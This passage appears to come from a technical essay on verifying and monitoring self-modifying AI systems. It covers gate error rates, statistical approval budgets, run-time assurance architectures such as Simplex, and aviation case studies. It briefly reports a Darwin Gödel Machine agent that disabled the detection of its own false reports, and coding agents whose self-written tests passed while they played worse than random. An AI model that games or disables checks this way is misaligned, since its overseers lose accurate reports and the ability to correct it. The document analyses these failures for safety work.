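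The paper also considers practical checks that look at a finite number of behaviours. A system can pass any such check by behaving well on the inputs the check covers, even if it behaves badly on all others. This is a real weakness of testing, but the paper's definition also excludes proofs about code, because the verifier can only watch what a program does, not read it. Anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is "output 0" knows what it does on every input.

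The paper also argues that supervising one AI with another only moves the problem up a level, because each supervisor would also be a general, self-modifying system. It gives a reason why a supervisor might need to be as expressive as the system it supervises, but not why the supervisor would have to modify itself, which a fixed proof checker does not do.

### Why engineers can often avoid these limits

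All these theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but engineers don't need one. They can accept only programs that are easy to check. Compilers for languages such as Java have done this for decades. They reject any program in which a number variable might receive text, even if the faulty line would never run. As a result, programmers have to rewrite some programs that would have worked.

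This is a good answer to the claim that verification is hopeless, and Moser and colleagues largely agree with the answer. They don't claim that their theorems rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings, and they recommend time limits, restricted languages for writing changes, and checks that give up completeness for safety. Also, none of the failures in the experiments on self-modifying agents, such as the insecure code that Roesner and Kohno's agents wrote, required a program that simulates its own gate.

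The answer is weaker for a self-modifying system, because the agent writes the candidate programs and nobody chooses them. If the agent learns from the gate's results, it may start to propose changes that the gate evaluates incorrectly. A sound gate rejects any change it can't verify, so such changes only waste time. Most practical gates aren't sound, so they can let these changes through. This is a practical problem that would exist even without Rice's theorem.

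These limits don't depend on the number of components. The candidate that defeats Moser and colleagues' gate can be a single short program, because it can refer to the gate and the score depends on behaviour without a time limit. A system of 20 components with ten states each is finite, so a computer could in principle answer every question about its behaviour, but its 10^20 states are too many to search. Time limits and restrictions on self-reference remove the logical obstacle but don't reduce the number of combinations. Dividing the system into modules does reduce that number, but it can't make an unrestricted module decidable.

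## How errors accumulate over many accepted changes

A gate with a false acceptance rate of 0.1% stops 999 of every 1,000 bad changes. That sounds strict, but a system that keeps changing itself may put a lot of bad changes to its gate. Write δ for the false acceptance rate and N for the number of bad proposals. The gate stops any one of them with probability 1 − δ, so if its mistakes are independent, it stops all N with probability (1 − δ)^N, and

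$$P(\text{at least one bad change accepted}) = 1-(1-\delta)^N$$

With a false acceptance rate δ of 0.1% and 1,000 bad proposals, the probability of accepting at least one is 63%. Keeping that probability to 5% requires a δ of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, the gate would have to reject about 60,000 known bad changes in a row before engineers could be confident that it met this rate. The maintenance agent's gate in the earlier example, with a δ of 5% and 40 bad proposals, would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

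One bad change is not always a disaster, because people may find and undo it. If the agent accepts one bad change a month and people take three months to find and undo each one, the agent has about three bad changes in place at any time. Some flaws last much longer, such as the instruction to skip a security check in Roesner and Kohno's agents.

### When mistakes depend on each other

A gate's mistakes are rarely independent, since changes of the same kind tend to get past it for the same reason. Suppose a gate reviews 1,000 bad proposals and has a 0.1% chance of a blind spot that lets them all through, but makes no other mistakes. The chance of at least one bad acceptance is then only 0.1%. At the other extreme, the gate might accept exactly one of the 1,000, which makes a bad acceptance certain. The average number of bad acceptances is one in both cases, as it is when the gate has an independent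 0.1% chance of accepting each proposal.

If each of N bad proposals has a probability δ of being accepted, the chance of accepting at least one is between δ and Nδ (capped at 100%), however the mistakes depend on each other. The upper limit, called the union bound, is therefore useful when that dependence is unknown. For 1,000 bad proposals, a δ of 0.005% keeps the chance of accepting any of them to at most 5%.

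That still assumes δ stays at 0.005% whatever has happened before. If the component that writes the proposals learns from the gate's decisions, δ can rise. For example, if δ starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 bad proposals, the chance that the gate has accepted at least one reaches 50% after 300 bad proposals, compared with 26% with a constant δ.

Performance can also decline through losses too small to notice. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software may be updated whenever the new version is at most one percentage point less accurate than the last. After 20 updates it could be 20 points worse, although every update met the rule. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), by Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon, reports simulations in which bio-creep happened regularly under approval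 policies without a guaranteed error rate. Two policies with such a guarantee controlled it and still approved most of the useful updates. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that such guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same. That assumption may not hold, because patients change over the years, as do the jobs of an agent that edits its own notes and tools.

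### A finite total risk and endless improvement

A system with no planned end date needs more than a small δ. If δ stays constant, however small, a bad acceptance becomes practically certain as bad proposals keep coming. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, therefore sets two conditions. Let δ_n be the gate's false acceptance rate at step n and a_n the probability that it accepts a good change at that step:

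$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} a_n = \infty$$

The first condition keeps the total risk finite, so δ_n must shrink over time. The second requires that the gate never effectively stop accepting good changes.

These conditions conflict if the gate is a statistical classifier and its measurements overlap for good and bad changes. Suppose the gate gives each change a single score. Scores for bad changes follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for good changes follow one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The gate accepts every change that scores above a cut-off.

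| False acceptance rate | Cut-off | Good changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.8% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.009% |

A stricter cut-off shuts out nearly all the good changes along with the bad ones. Scrivens proves a general limit of this kind:

$$a_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta}, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

C and β depend on how much the good and bad changes overlap. If the overlap is large enough and δ_n shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by n^p for some p > 1, then the sum of the a_n is also finite, and the system almost surely stops improving after a finite number of accepted changes.

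An exception is risk that shrinks more slowly. With δ_n = 1/(n ln² n), where ln is the natural logarithm, the total risk is only just finite, and the best possible classifier can meet both conditions. It still accepts very few changes. For the two bell curves above and a total risk of 1 (the sum of the δ_n), Scrivens calculates that no classifier can accept more than about 87 good changes in a million steps, even if every proposal is good. This is the 0.0087% in the last row of the table. Going from 10,000 steps to a million raises the limit only from 33 to 87.

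Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes within a region already proved safe. The larger number comes from assuming that half of the safe changes fall inside the region at every step. "Good" in these theorems means safe, not necessarily better, so a system that drifted inside a tiny safe region would meet both conditions without ever improving.

The theorem also assumes that changes are continuous adjustments of numbers, so it doesn't directly cover edits to prompts or skills, though a similar choice arises with a gate that can't distinguish good edits from bad ones. In a second paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifiers on a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot past obstacles. All 18 failed the two conditions, which was almost certain to happen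 because any gate whose error rate doesn't shrink fails the first condition by definition. The individual rates are more informative. One large network classified all its training examples correctly, yet over 200 new trials it accepted about 26% of the bad changes and only 33% of the good ones. Another gate, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42.

### Staying inside a region known to be safe

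The region works as follows. Start with a system known to be safe, and let m be its safety margin, such as the closest the robot ever comes to an obstacle. Let L be a limit on how much its behaviour can change per unit of change in its parameters. Any version whose parameters lie within a distance

$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

of the original must then be safe, because its path can't shift by as much as m. In one of the robot experiments, m was 0.326 and L was about 44.6, so r was 0.0073. The gate only has to measure a distance, which took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation.

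The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes overlap, and there is none in a region with no bad changes. The gain comes from what the engineers already know, since they need a safe starting system, a complete list of the situations it will face, its margin in each, and a trustworthy L. For the robot, the list had 100 pairs of starting points and targets, and the guarantee covers only those. L also gets harder to determine precisely as networks grow. With the proved values of L, the safe radius shrank from 0.0090 for a network of 84 parameters to 0.00003 for one of 17,408.

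Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, by changing 147,456 parameters added for further training. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the region passed, but so did 92 of the 100 outside it, so the test was easy to pass. Fifty passes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

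Several other details weaken the result. Scrivens estimated L from random probes and multiplied the estimate by five for safety. Dividing the margin by this value gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the overall size of the parameters, so the cap determined the region. The gate accepted 50 of the 142 safe changes tested, and this reported rate of 35% would have been different if the experiment had drawn fewer changes from outside the region. Random changes also affect a network less than the changes a self-improving system would choose, because most random directions hardly alter what the network does. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a language model, but gives little evidence about whether it would keep one safe.

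To get beyond the first region, the system can move to the region's edge, run a full safety check there and draw a new region. Scrivens did this ten times with a simulated robot arm among obstacles. In the run shown in detail, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 because the fastest movements passed close to the obstacles. Four of the five runs had no false acceptances. The fifth had six in 400 checks, which shouldn't be possible if L is right. In a version without obstacles, the margin grew.

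Chaining regions brings back the original problem in a milder form, because each new region depends on another full check that could be wrong. When Scrivens applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, 200 training steps needed 42 full checks. Each check used ten hostile prompts, and the model passed all 42. With 50 prompts per check, the model failed 20 of 49, and the final model fell slightly short of the standard.

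### An error budget for the whole run

A gate can also collect more evidence about each change as the run goes on. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof that a rewrite is useful with a statistical test, and set a budget for mistakes over the system's whole life. If the budget is 5%, the kth test may wrongly accept a change with probability at most

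$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

This allows a 2.5% chance of error for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These allowances add up to at most 5%, no matter how many tests are run. By the union bound, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is also at most 5%, regardless of how the attempts depend on each other.

Each test has to be valid given everything that happened before it. The system first freezes the candidate, then compares it with the current version on fresh random examples. Failed attempts use up their allowance too, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The evaluator, the test data and the record of the allowance all have to be out of the system's reach.

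Stricter tests need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a candidate is better by μ on average, and the test should detect this with probability 1 − β. By Wu and colleagues' formula, it is enough if the number of paired comparisons exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

To have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1, the first test needs about 2,400 comparisons and the thousandth needs about 6,300. That is less than three times as many, even though the allowance for error is about 500,000 times smaller (0.000005% instead of 2.5%).

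Running more comparisons per change gets around Scrivens's result, which assumes that the overlap between good and bad changes stays the same, by reducing that overlap. The conflict returns if the evidence per test is limited. Wu and colleagues prove that, under a condition that limits how much any one test can reveal, a gate of this type accepts only finitely many changes. Halving the gain from a change also quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

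In a simulation of a change with a real gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations per test, the chance of accepting the change was 29% at the ordinary 5% error level but under 5% at the stricter level used for the tenth test. Even the best possible test at that stricter level would have accepted the change only 15% of the time.

The experiments don't show that the full method has a clear advantage over simpler rules. In one, Wu and colleagues ran a program for calculating integrals 2,000 times, and in each run it adjusted its own settings over 40 rounds. A quick screening test on eight examples let through at least one harmful change in 76.5% of the runs. The full method let none through but used nearly nine times as much computation. Testing every change at the ordinary 5% level also let none through, and used less computation than the full method. In a second, artificial experiment, the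 lifetime budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from nearly 4% to about 0.2%. However, almost all the mistakes it prevented were accepting changes that had no effect, and it also accepted fewer useful changes.

They also tested the method on two proposed changes to an image classifier. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than its parent in 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but the advantage disappeared in the fresh comparisons, and the gate rejected it. The current version of the paper treats the longer learning runs from 2025 as exploratory, because their records don't establish that the accepted changes passed a valid test.

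### Higher scores from a worse system

An error budget limits mistakes about the measured score. If that score leaves something out, a system can get worse with every correctly accepted change. Moser and colleagues give a construction in which this happens at every step. The gate runs each version on a fixed set of tasks and counts the correct answers that arrive within a time limit. The true score counts every correct answer, however late. With four tasks, three successive versions do the following:

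| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right, late | Right, late | Right, late | Right, late | 0 | 4 |
| Second | Right, on time | Right, late | Right, late | Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Third | Right, on time | Right, on time | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 2 |

Each change makes one task faster and breaks another that the system had been answering correctly but late. The gate doesn't count late answers, so it records the gain but not the loss. For the same reason, a rule against failing any previously passed task wouldn't help. With 2k tasks, k such changes can raise the measured score from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

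This can happen without anyone trying to fool the gate. The gate also makes no mistakes about the measured score, so it could be sound and complete for that score, which is possible within the limits on judging a single update when time is bounded. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally rerunning the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would show scores of 4, 3 and 2 in the example. This works when the original evaluation was too short, but it doesn't help with properties that engineers haven't thought to measure.

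### Wearing out a test set

Even a test that measures the right thing becomes less informative with use. Suppose the maintenance agent's owner keeps 100 jobs for testing, and the agent tries 200 revisions of its prompt, none of which changes its 70% chance of completing any given job. The best of the 200 will probably complete about 82 of the 100 jobs by luck, and the agent will adopt it as an improvement of 12 points. On 100 new jobs, that revision would complete about 70.

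This can happen even if the agent never sees the test jobs. Each verdict reveals a little about them, and later proposals build on earlier verdicts, so the agent gradually fits itself to those 100 jobs. Statistical guarantees that assume a version was chosen independently of the test data then no longer apply.

Using fresh jobs for every test would solve the problem, but they may be scarce. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which needs fewer of them. The tester keeps one set of examples that the developer can study freely and a second, hidden set. When the developer asks how well a version does, a program compares the version's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program returns the one from the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the version has probably been fitted to the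 open set, and the program returns the hidden score with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold.

The developer can then use the hidden set for far more tests than if they saw its exact scores. The set eventually becomes unusable, because each test that reveals a large difference uses up part of a fixed allowance. The method protects only against fitting to particular examples, so if the agent's work changes, the hidden examples may no longer represent it.

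### Systems that choose their own successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, usually a high-scoring one with few offspring, and the parent rewrites its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. In a separate experiment, one version got past a check for false reports by disabling the means of detecting them.

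The archive limits the effects of a bad change to the descendants of the agent that made it, and lets the system go back to an older branch. But the system chooses among branches by their scores, so a flaw that doesn't lower the score can spread with a successful branch.

Pu and colleagues report that the Self-Improving Coding Agent's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose similarly, from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 self-edits. Picking the highest of several scores on the same tasks inflates the result somewhat, but the typical random error with 50 tasks is about seven points, so luck can't explain a gain of 36 points.

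An agent that writes its own tests has far less protection. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could revise both its program and the tests that judged it. The experimenters measured real performance in games the models never saw.

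All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 played worse than random button-pressing. GPT-5.5's programs got full marks on its tests in all five games, but its Pong program lost every point. Six of the 15 were Pong programs, and random play in Pong scores so close to the minimum that "worse than random" means little. The hidden games also differed slightly from the ones available to the models, for example by sometimes repeating an action. Part of the gap between test scores and play therefore comes from unfamiliar conditions and would have appeared even with honest, careful tests.

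Some programs improved before they got worse. In one run, a program for the game Breakout reached a score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all of its own tests throughout. Pu and colleagues cite a related result, in which a model's reviews of its own code became more favourable as the code got worse.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules for improving the models' tests. One let a model change its tests only to make them stricter, though a stricter test is not necessarily more relevant. The other required each program to beat a trivial opponent. On Breakout, both rules gave worse results than no protection for four of the six models tested.

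Their remedy, SEAL, compares each new program with the current one in a fixed set of hidden games and keeps the current one if the new program is clearly worse. The model is told only whether its change was accepted. On Breakout, SEAL improved the final score for all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. Showing the models the hidden scores helped none of them, and one model's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7. This would be expected if the models used the scores to fit their programs to the hidden games, but the evidence is weak because there were only three runs per model and results varied greatly between runs.

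A comparison with equal numbers of proposals suggests that much of SEAL's benefit comes from restoring the previous version when a change is rejected. Without protection, the final Breakout score averaged 7.7 across four models. A gate that used the models' own tests but restored the previous version after a rejection raised the average to 13.9, and SEAL raised it to 15.4. Scores in the hidden games can also be misleading. In one run, SEAL accepted a program whose hidden-game score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its score in the separate final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

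## Monitoring at run time and limiting what may change

A gate that runs long enough will probably accept a bad change, so engineers also try to limit what a bad change can do. If they can't verify the part of a system that keeps changing, they can verify a simpler, fixed part that keeps the changing part within bounds.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha gives the example of two programs that sort a list. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The system tries the fast program first and allows it only to rearrange items, so it can't add, alter or lose any. The system then goes through the result once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses a deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. For 1,000 items, the check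 takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program may need 499,500.

The result is correct whatever the fast program or any later version of it does. Sha notes that this would hold even if a person did the sorting by hand. The restriction matters as much as the check, because without it a program could pass the check by returning a list of 1,000 zeros.

### The Simplex architecture

Sorting is an easy case because a computer can check the answer, but it often can't check whether a particular movement of an aircraft's rudder is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore requires only that a simple, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards.

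The Simplex architecture has three parts. An unverified controller normally runs the system. A verified fallback controller performs less well but keeps the system safe. A switch, also verified, checks each command from the unverified controller and hands control to the fallback if the command could put the system into a state it can't recover from. Sha described the design in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Foo's slides on the article, reliability depends mainly on a simple, dependable core and less on having several different versions of a program. In a doctoral thesis, Crenshaw (2008) treats Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the result is as safe as one and has the features of the other.

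Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary software uses control laws from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle.

Engineers call this and related designs run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes, because the proof makes no assumptions about that controller. This is a big advantage for a self-modifying system, whose main controller could pass through any of 3.5 billion configurations without affecting the proof. But the proof covers only the limits that the fixed part enforces, so it can show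 that a car won't hit a wall but not that it will reach its destination.

The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

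### Why the switch must act early

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a system that is within its limits now from one that can also stay within them. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The switch has to keep the car from reaching such a state.

Suppose a car approaches a wall at speed v and its brakes can slow it by a metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

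$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 8, this comes to 25 metres. A monitor that braked only when the wall was 5 metres away would reduce the impact speed to about 18 metres per second.

Even 25 metres is slightly too late, because the monitor makes its checks at intervals. Let τ be the time between checks and u the greatest acceleration the unverified controller can command. If the monitor lets that controller continue, the car may travel further and speed up before the next check. The monitor therefore has to brake now if the distance d to the wall is less than

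$$v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}u\tau^2 + \frac{(v+u\tau)^2}{2a}$$

With ten checks per second and u equal to 3, this is 27.8 metres. With one check per second it is 54.6 metres, so the slower monitor has to intervene at about twice the distance. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general form of this method, in which the designer shrinks the region from which recovery is possible by a margin that depends on how fast the system can change and how long each time step lasts.

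The result also depends on the value of a. If rain halves it to 4, a car that starts braking 27.8 metres from the wall hits it at about 13 metres per second. The designer could always assume wet roads, but then the monitor would brake at 53.5 metres on dry roads too, taking control when the car was in no danger.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to avoid such early switching. They calculate in advance where recovery is possible under many conditions, and the switch uses the results that fit the current ones. It can also choose among several fallback controllers. They tested this in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, with a main controller that had learned by imitation. Because they had done most of the calculation beforehand, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average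 and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

A switch can also flip back and forth rapidly when the system is near the boundary. Jäger and colleagues describe this problem in a related design that corrects individual commands, where the flipping makes movements jerky and wears out the machinery. One remedy is to leave the fallback in control until the system is well away from the boundary.

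A monitor has to stop a change early enough to leave time to undo it. Suppose the maintenance agent may upgrade a database until 6.00 in the morning, when users return, and restoring the old database from a backup takes 40 minutes. The monitor has to stop an unfinished upgrade by 5.20, and earlier as the database grows and takes longer to restore.

### Keeping the fixed part fixed

Sha lists three conditions for the guarantee. Faults in the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must keep working despite every fault the designers have allowed for. Ordinary computers can fail to meet these conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the fallback and the switch must both run in every cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. One solution Sha mentions is to build the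 trusted part directly into a separate chip.

The maintenance agent's editor and package installer must therefore have no access to the monitor or the backups. Otherwise the agent could change the monitor, just as it can change the other 20 components.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with run-time checks. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Jäger and colleagues warn that such checks may not finish in time on a small onboard computer. For systems with many parts, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses assume–guarantee reasoning to work out each component's switching rule separately.

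### Software that rechecks itself

A Simplex monitor enforces a fixed limit. Some self-adaptive systems also recalculate at run time whether their current configuration still meets its requirements, usually in a loop of four steps called monitor, analyse, plan and execute.

Consider an underwater vehicle that has to take 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres. Its sensor takes five measurements a second, and each has an 80% chance of being accurate. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle covers 10 metres in five seconds and gets 20 accurate measurements on average. Then the sensor slows to four measurements a second:

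1. The monitoring step detects the lower rate and enters it into a probabilistic model of the vehicle.
2. The analysis step finds that the vehicle now gets only 16 accurate measurements per 10 metres. It also works out what other configurations would achieve.
3. The planning step chooses one that meets the requirement, such as slowing to 1.6 metres per second or switching on a second sensor.
4. The execution step makes the change.

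Real models also include the chance that sensors fail and recover, and a model checker calculates the probabilities. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), checking one configuration of a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors took less than 10 milliseconds, and checking all the alternatives after a change took less than 1.5 seconds. The vehicle can move to a failsafe configuration while it waits for the result. For a currency-trading system, the same checks took under 30 milliseconds and under two seconds.

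The times grew exponentially as the researchers increased the number of sensors to six, which is usual in model checking. They considered their method suitable for systems that choose among up to a few hundred configurations.

*A Case Study on Formal Verification of Self-Adaptive Behaviors in a Decentralized System* (2012) gives more detailed figures for design-stage checks of a traffic camera network that reorganises itself when a camera fails.

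| Check | 6 cameras | 60 cameras |
|---|---|---|
| The system works properly | 1.2 seconds | 197.3 seconds |
| The system never deadlocks | 7.2 seconds | 1,330.6 seconds |

With ten times as many cameras, the two checks took 164 and 185 times as long, so the time grew somewhat faster than the square of the number of cameras. That is much slower than exponential growth, but the researchers achieved it only by restricting which events could happen. When they allowed cameras to fail at random, they ran into state explosion. Even with the restriction, the second check took 22 minutes, which is far too long for a system that has to respond to a failure within seconds.

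Approximate checks are faster. *ActivFORMS* (2019) describes a method that estimates the result by running a model many times, and applies it to a network of 15 small wireless sensors. Reducing the permitted error from 2% to 0.5% raised the average time from 2.51 to 17.83 milliseconds. Systems can also save recent results or check likely future configurations while they are idle. *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration* proposes both, because exact checking is often too slow for real systems. On a version of the underwater vehicle, saving results and checking ahead cut the average time more than tenfold in many scenarios.

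The maintenance agent would need to check only the configuration it is about to adopt, so the main obstacle is the lack of a predictive model, not speed. Engineers can model the underwater vehicle because they can measure how often its sensors fail, and they list its possible configurations beforehand. Nobody has a comparable model that predicts how a language model will respond to a newly written note.

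### The X-15 and later adaptive aircraft

Aircraft engineers dealt with self-adjusting software long before there were AI agents. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 successful flights between 1959 and 1968. Two of the three aircraft had conventional stability systems with fixed settings, and the third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967, X-15-3 went out of control and broke apart, killing its pilot, Michael Adams.

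The MH-96 constantly adjusted its gain, or how strongly it responded to a given error. A high gain makes an aircraft follow commands closely, but too high a gain makes it oscillate. The controller raised the gain until it detected oscillation at around half a cycle per second, then lowered it again. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reports that pilots generally rated X-15-3 as highly as the other two aircraft or higher. They returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010).

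In their reconstruction, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls at 85,000 feet. The aircraft's heading began to drift, and at the flight's peak of 266,000 feet, it pointed 15 degrees right of its path. It then descended sideways and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams got out of the spin, but the aircraft was now diving upside down. The MH-96 began to oscillate steadily, which prevented further recovery.

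To test this account, Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and its controller and reduced the effect of one control surface on the right side by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its planned path and went into a spinning dive, and its adaptive gain began to oscillate. Unlike the real aircraft, it didn't roll excessively during a planned rocking of the wings, and it never came out of its spin. Dydek and colleagues conclude that the failure changed the aircraft so much that it no longer resembled the model used to design the controller, and adjusting the gain couldn't compensate.

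The MH-96 lowered its gain when it detected oscillation. But the trouble in 1967 began as a slow drift, which such a safeguard isn't designed to detect.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller for the X-15, with a stability proof that accounts for how far the control surfaces can move. In the simulation it recovered from the same failure and completed the flight. Their claim that all 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller goes too far, since they simulated only one failure and had inferred its size themselves. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) find that failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft, and that the design of the cockpit displays contributed to the crash. Replacing the adaptive controller alone might therefore not have saved the aircraft.

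NASA later tested neural networks that adapted during flight on a modified F-15. According to NASA's fact sheet, the programme's objectives included procedures for verifying such networks. The aircraft's design resembled Simplex. Bosworth's presentation *F-15 IFCS* shows that the software had a conventional mode and an enhanced research mode. The network ran on a separate research processor, while limits and safety monitors ran on the flight-critical one. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth describes a test in which the aircraft suddenly became less stable, as it might after damage. Because the software could return to its conventional mode, engineers could run this test in flight without first proving what the network would learn.

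### Reducing what can change

Monitoring does not reduce the number of possible combinations, but designers can reduce it by freezing some components, restricting changes to others, and isolating components from each other.

Suppose the maintenance agent's owner freezes eight of its 20 components: the language model, the test suite, the routine that proposes changes, the reviewing prompt, the test runner, the package installer and the two pieces of program code. Only people can then update these. With three versions of each of the other 12 components, the number of configurations drops from 3.5 billion to 531,441. The number of pairs that can change drops much less, from 190 to 162, because only 28 pairs have both components frozen. Freezing also keeps the agent from weakening its own gate, which is probably more important than either reduction. However, the agent can no longer improve the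 frozen components, and some of its best improvements might have been there.

Developers can let a component change while limiting how it changes. For example, the agent could record each note in a form with a package name, a version, a date and a result, instead of as free text, and each note could expire after 30 days. The note about installing packages from the local disk would then have expired before it did any harm, and the agent couldn't have used it to turn one success into general advice. Approval rules can use such limits too, by accepting certain kinds of change in advance.

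Isolation reduces the number of pairs the most. If the owner divides the 20 components into four groups of five, each group contains 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, for a total of 40 instead of 190. The other 150 pairs can't interact directly as long as the barriers hold. The groups still have to exchange some data, so the owner declares which links are allowed. One link between every two groups adds six combinations to check, for a total of 46.

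For this agent, 46 is too low because every group uses the language model. The model belongs to one group and needs links to the 15 components outside it, which brings the total to 61. The owner can also run the model separately for each group and give it only that group's text, so that notes and prompts from different groups don't affect each other.

The barriers also have to restrict access. Separate folders aren't enough if every skill can read the whole disk. Suppose the skill that reads passwords and the skill that posts release announcements are in different groups, and the only link between them carries just a version number. The agent then can't publish a password by combining the two skills, whatever the model writes. But it also can't mention an installation problem in the announcement until somebody adds a link for that information.

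### Releasing changes gradually and undoing them

Staged release means trying a change on a small share of the work first. If the maintenance agent does 100 jobs a day and uses a new version of a skill for a tenth of them, it will have tried that version on 30 jobs after three days. A fault that spoils one job in ten has a 96% chance of appearing in those 30 jobs, and the damage is limited because the other 270 jobs used the old version. A fault that spoils one job in 200 has only a 14% chance of appearing.

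Staged release is worse at finding interactions between new changes. If the agent makes one change a day and tries each for three days, three changes are on trial at any time. When each change goes to a random tenth of the jobs, only one job in 1,000 gets all three, or about one every ten days. Most sets of three will finish their trials without ever running in the same job. The agent could try one change at a time, but that would limit it to about 120 changes a year.

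The owner needs a way to reverse changes that cause problems later. Suppose the agent has accepted 70 changes and the 40th is bad. Undoing only that one leaves the 30 later changes in a combination that has never run. Restoring a complete copy of the agent from just before the 40th change loses the 30 later changes, most of which may be good, but gives a configuration that has run before. Complete copies are therefore worth keeping, even if the owner first tries to undo the single change.

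### Where these methods fail

A monitor needs something to measure while there is still time to act. It can track the distance to a wall and trigger the brakes before a collision, but a patch with a security hole may give no sign until somebody exploits it. A monitor can still block particular actions, such as sending data to an unknown address, but only if its designers anticipated them.

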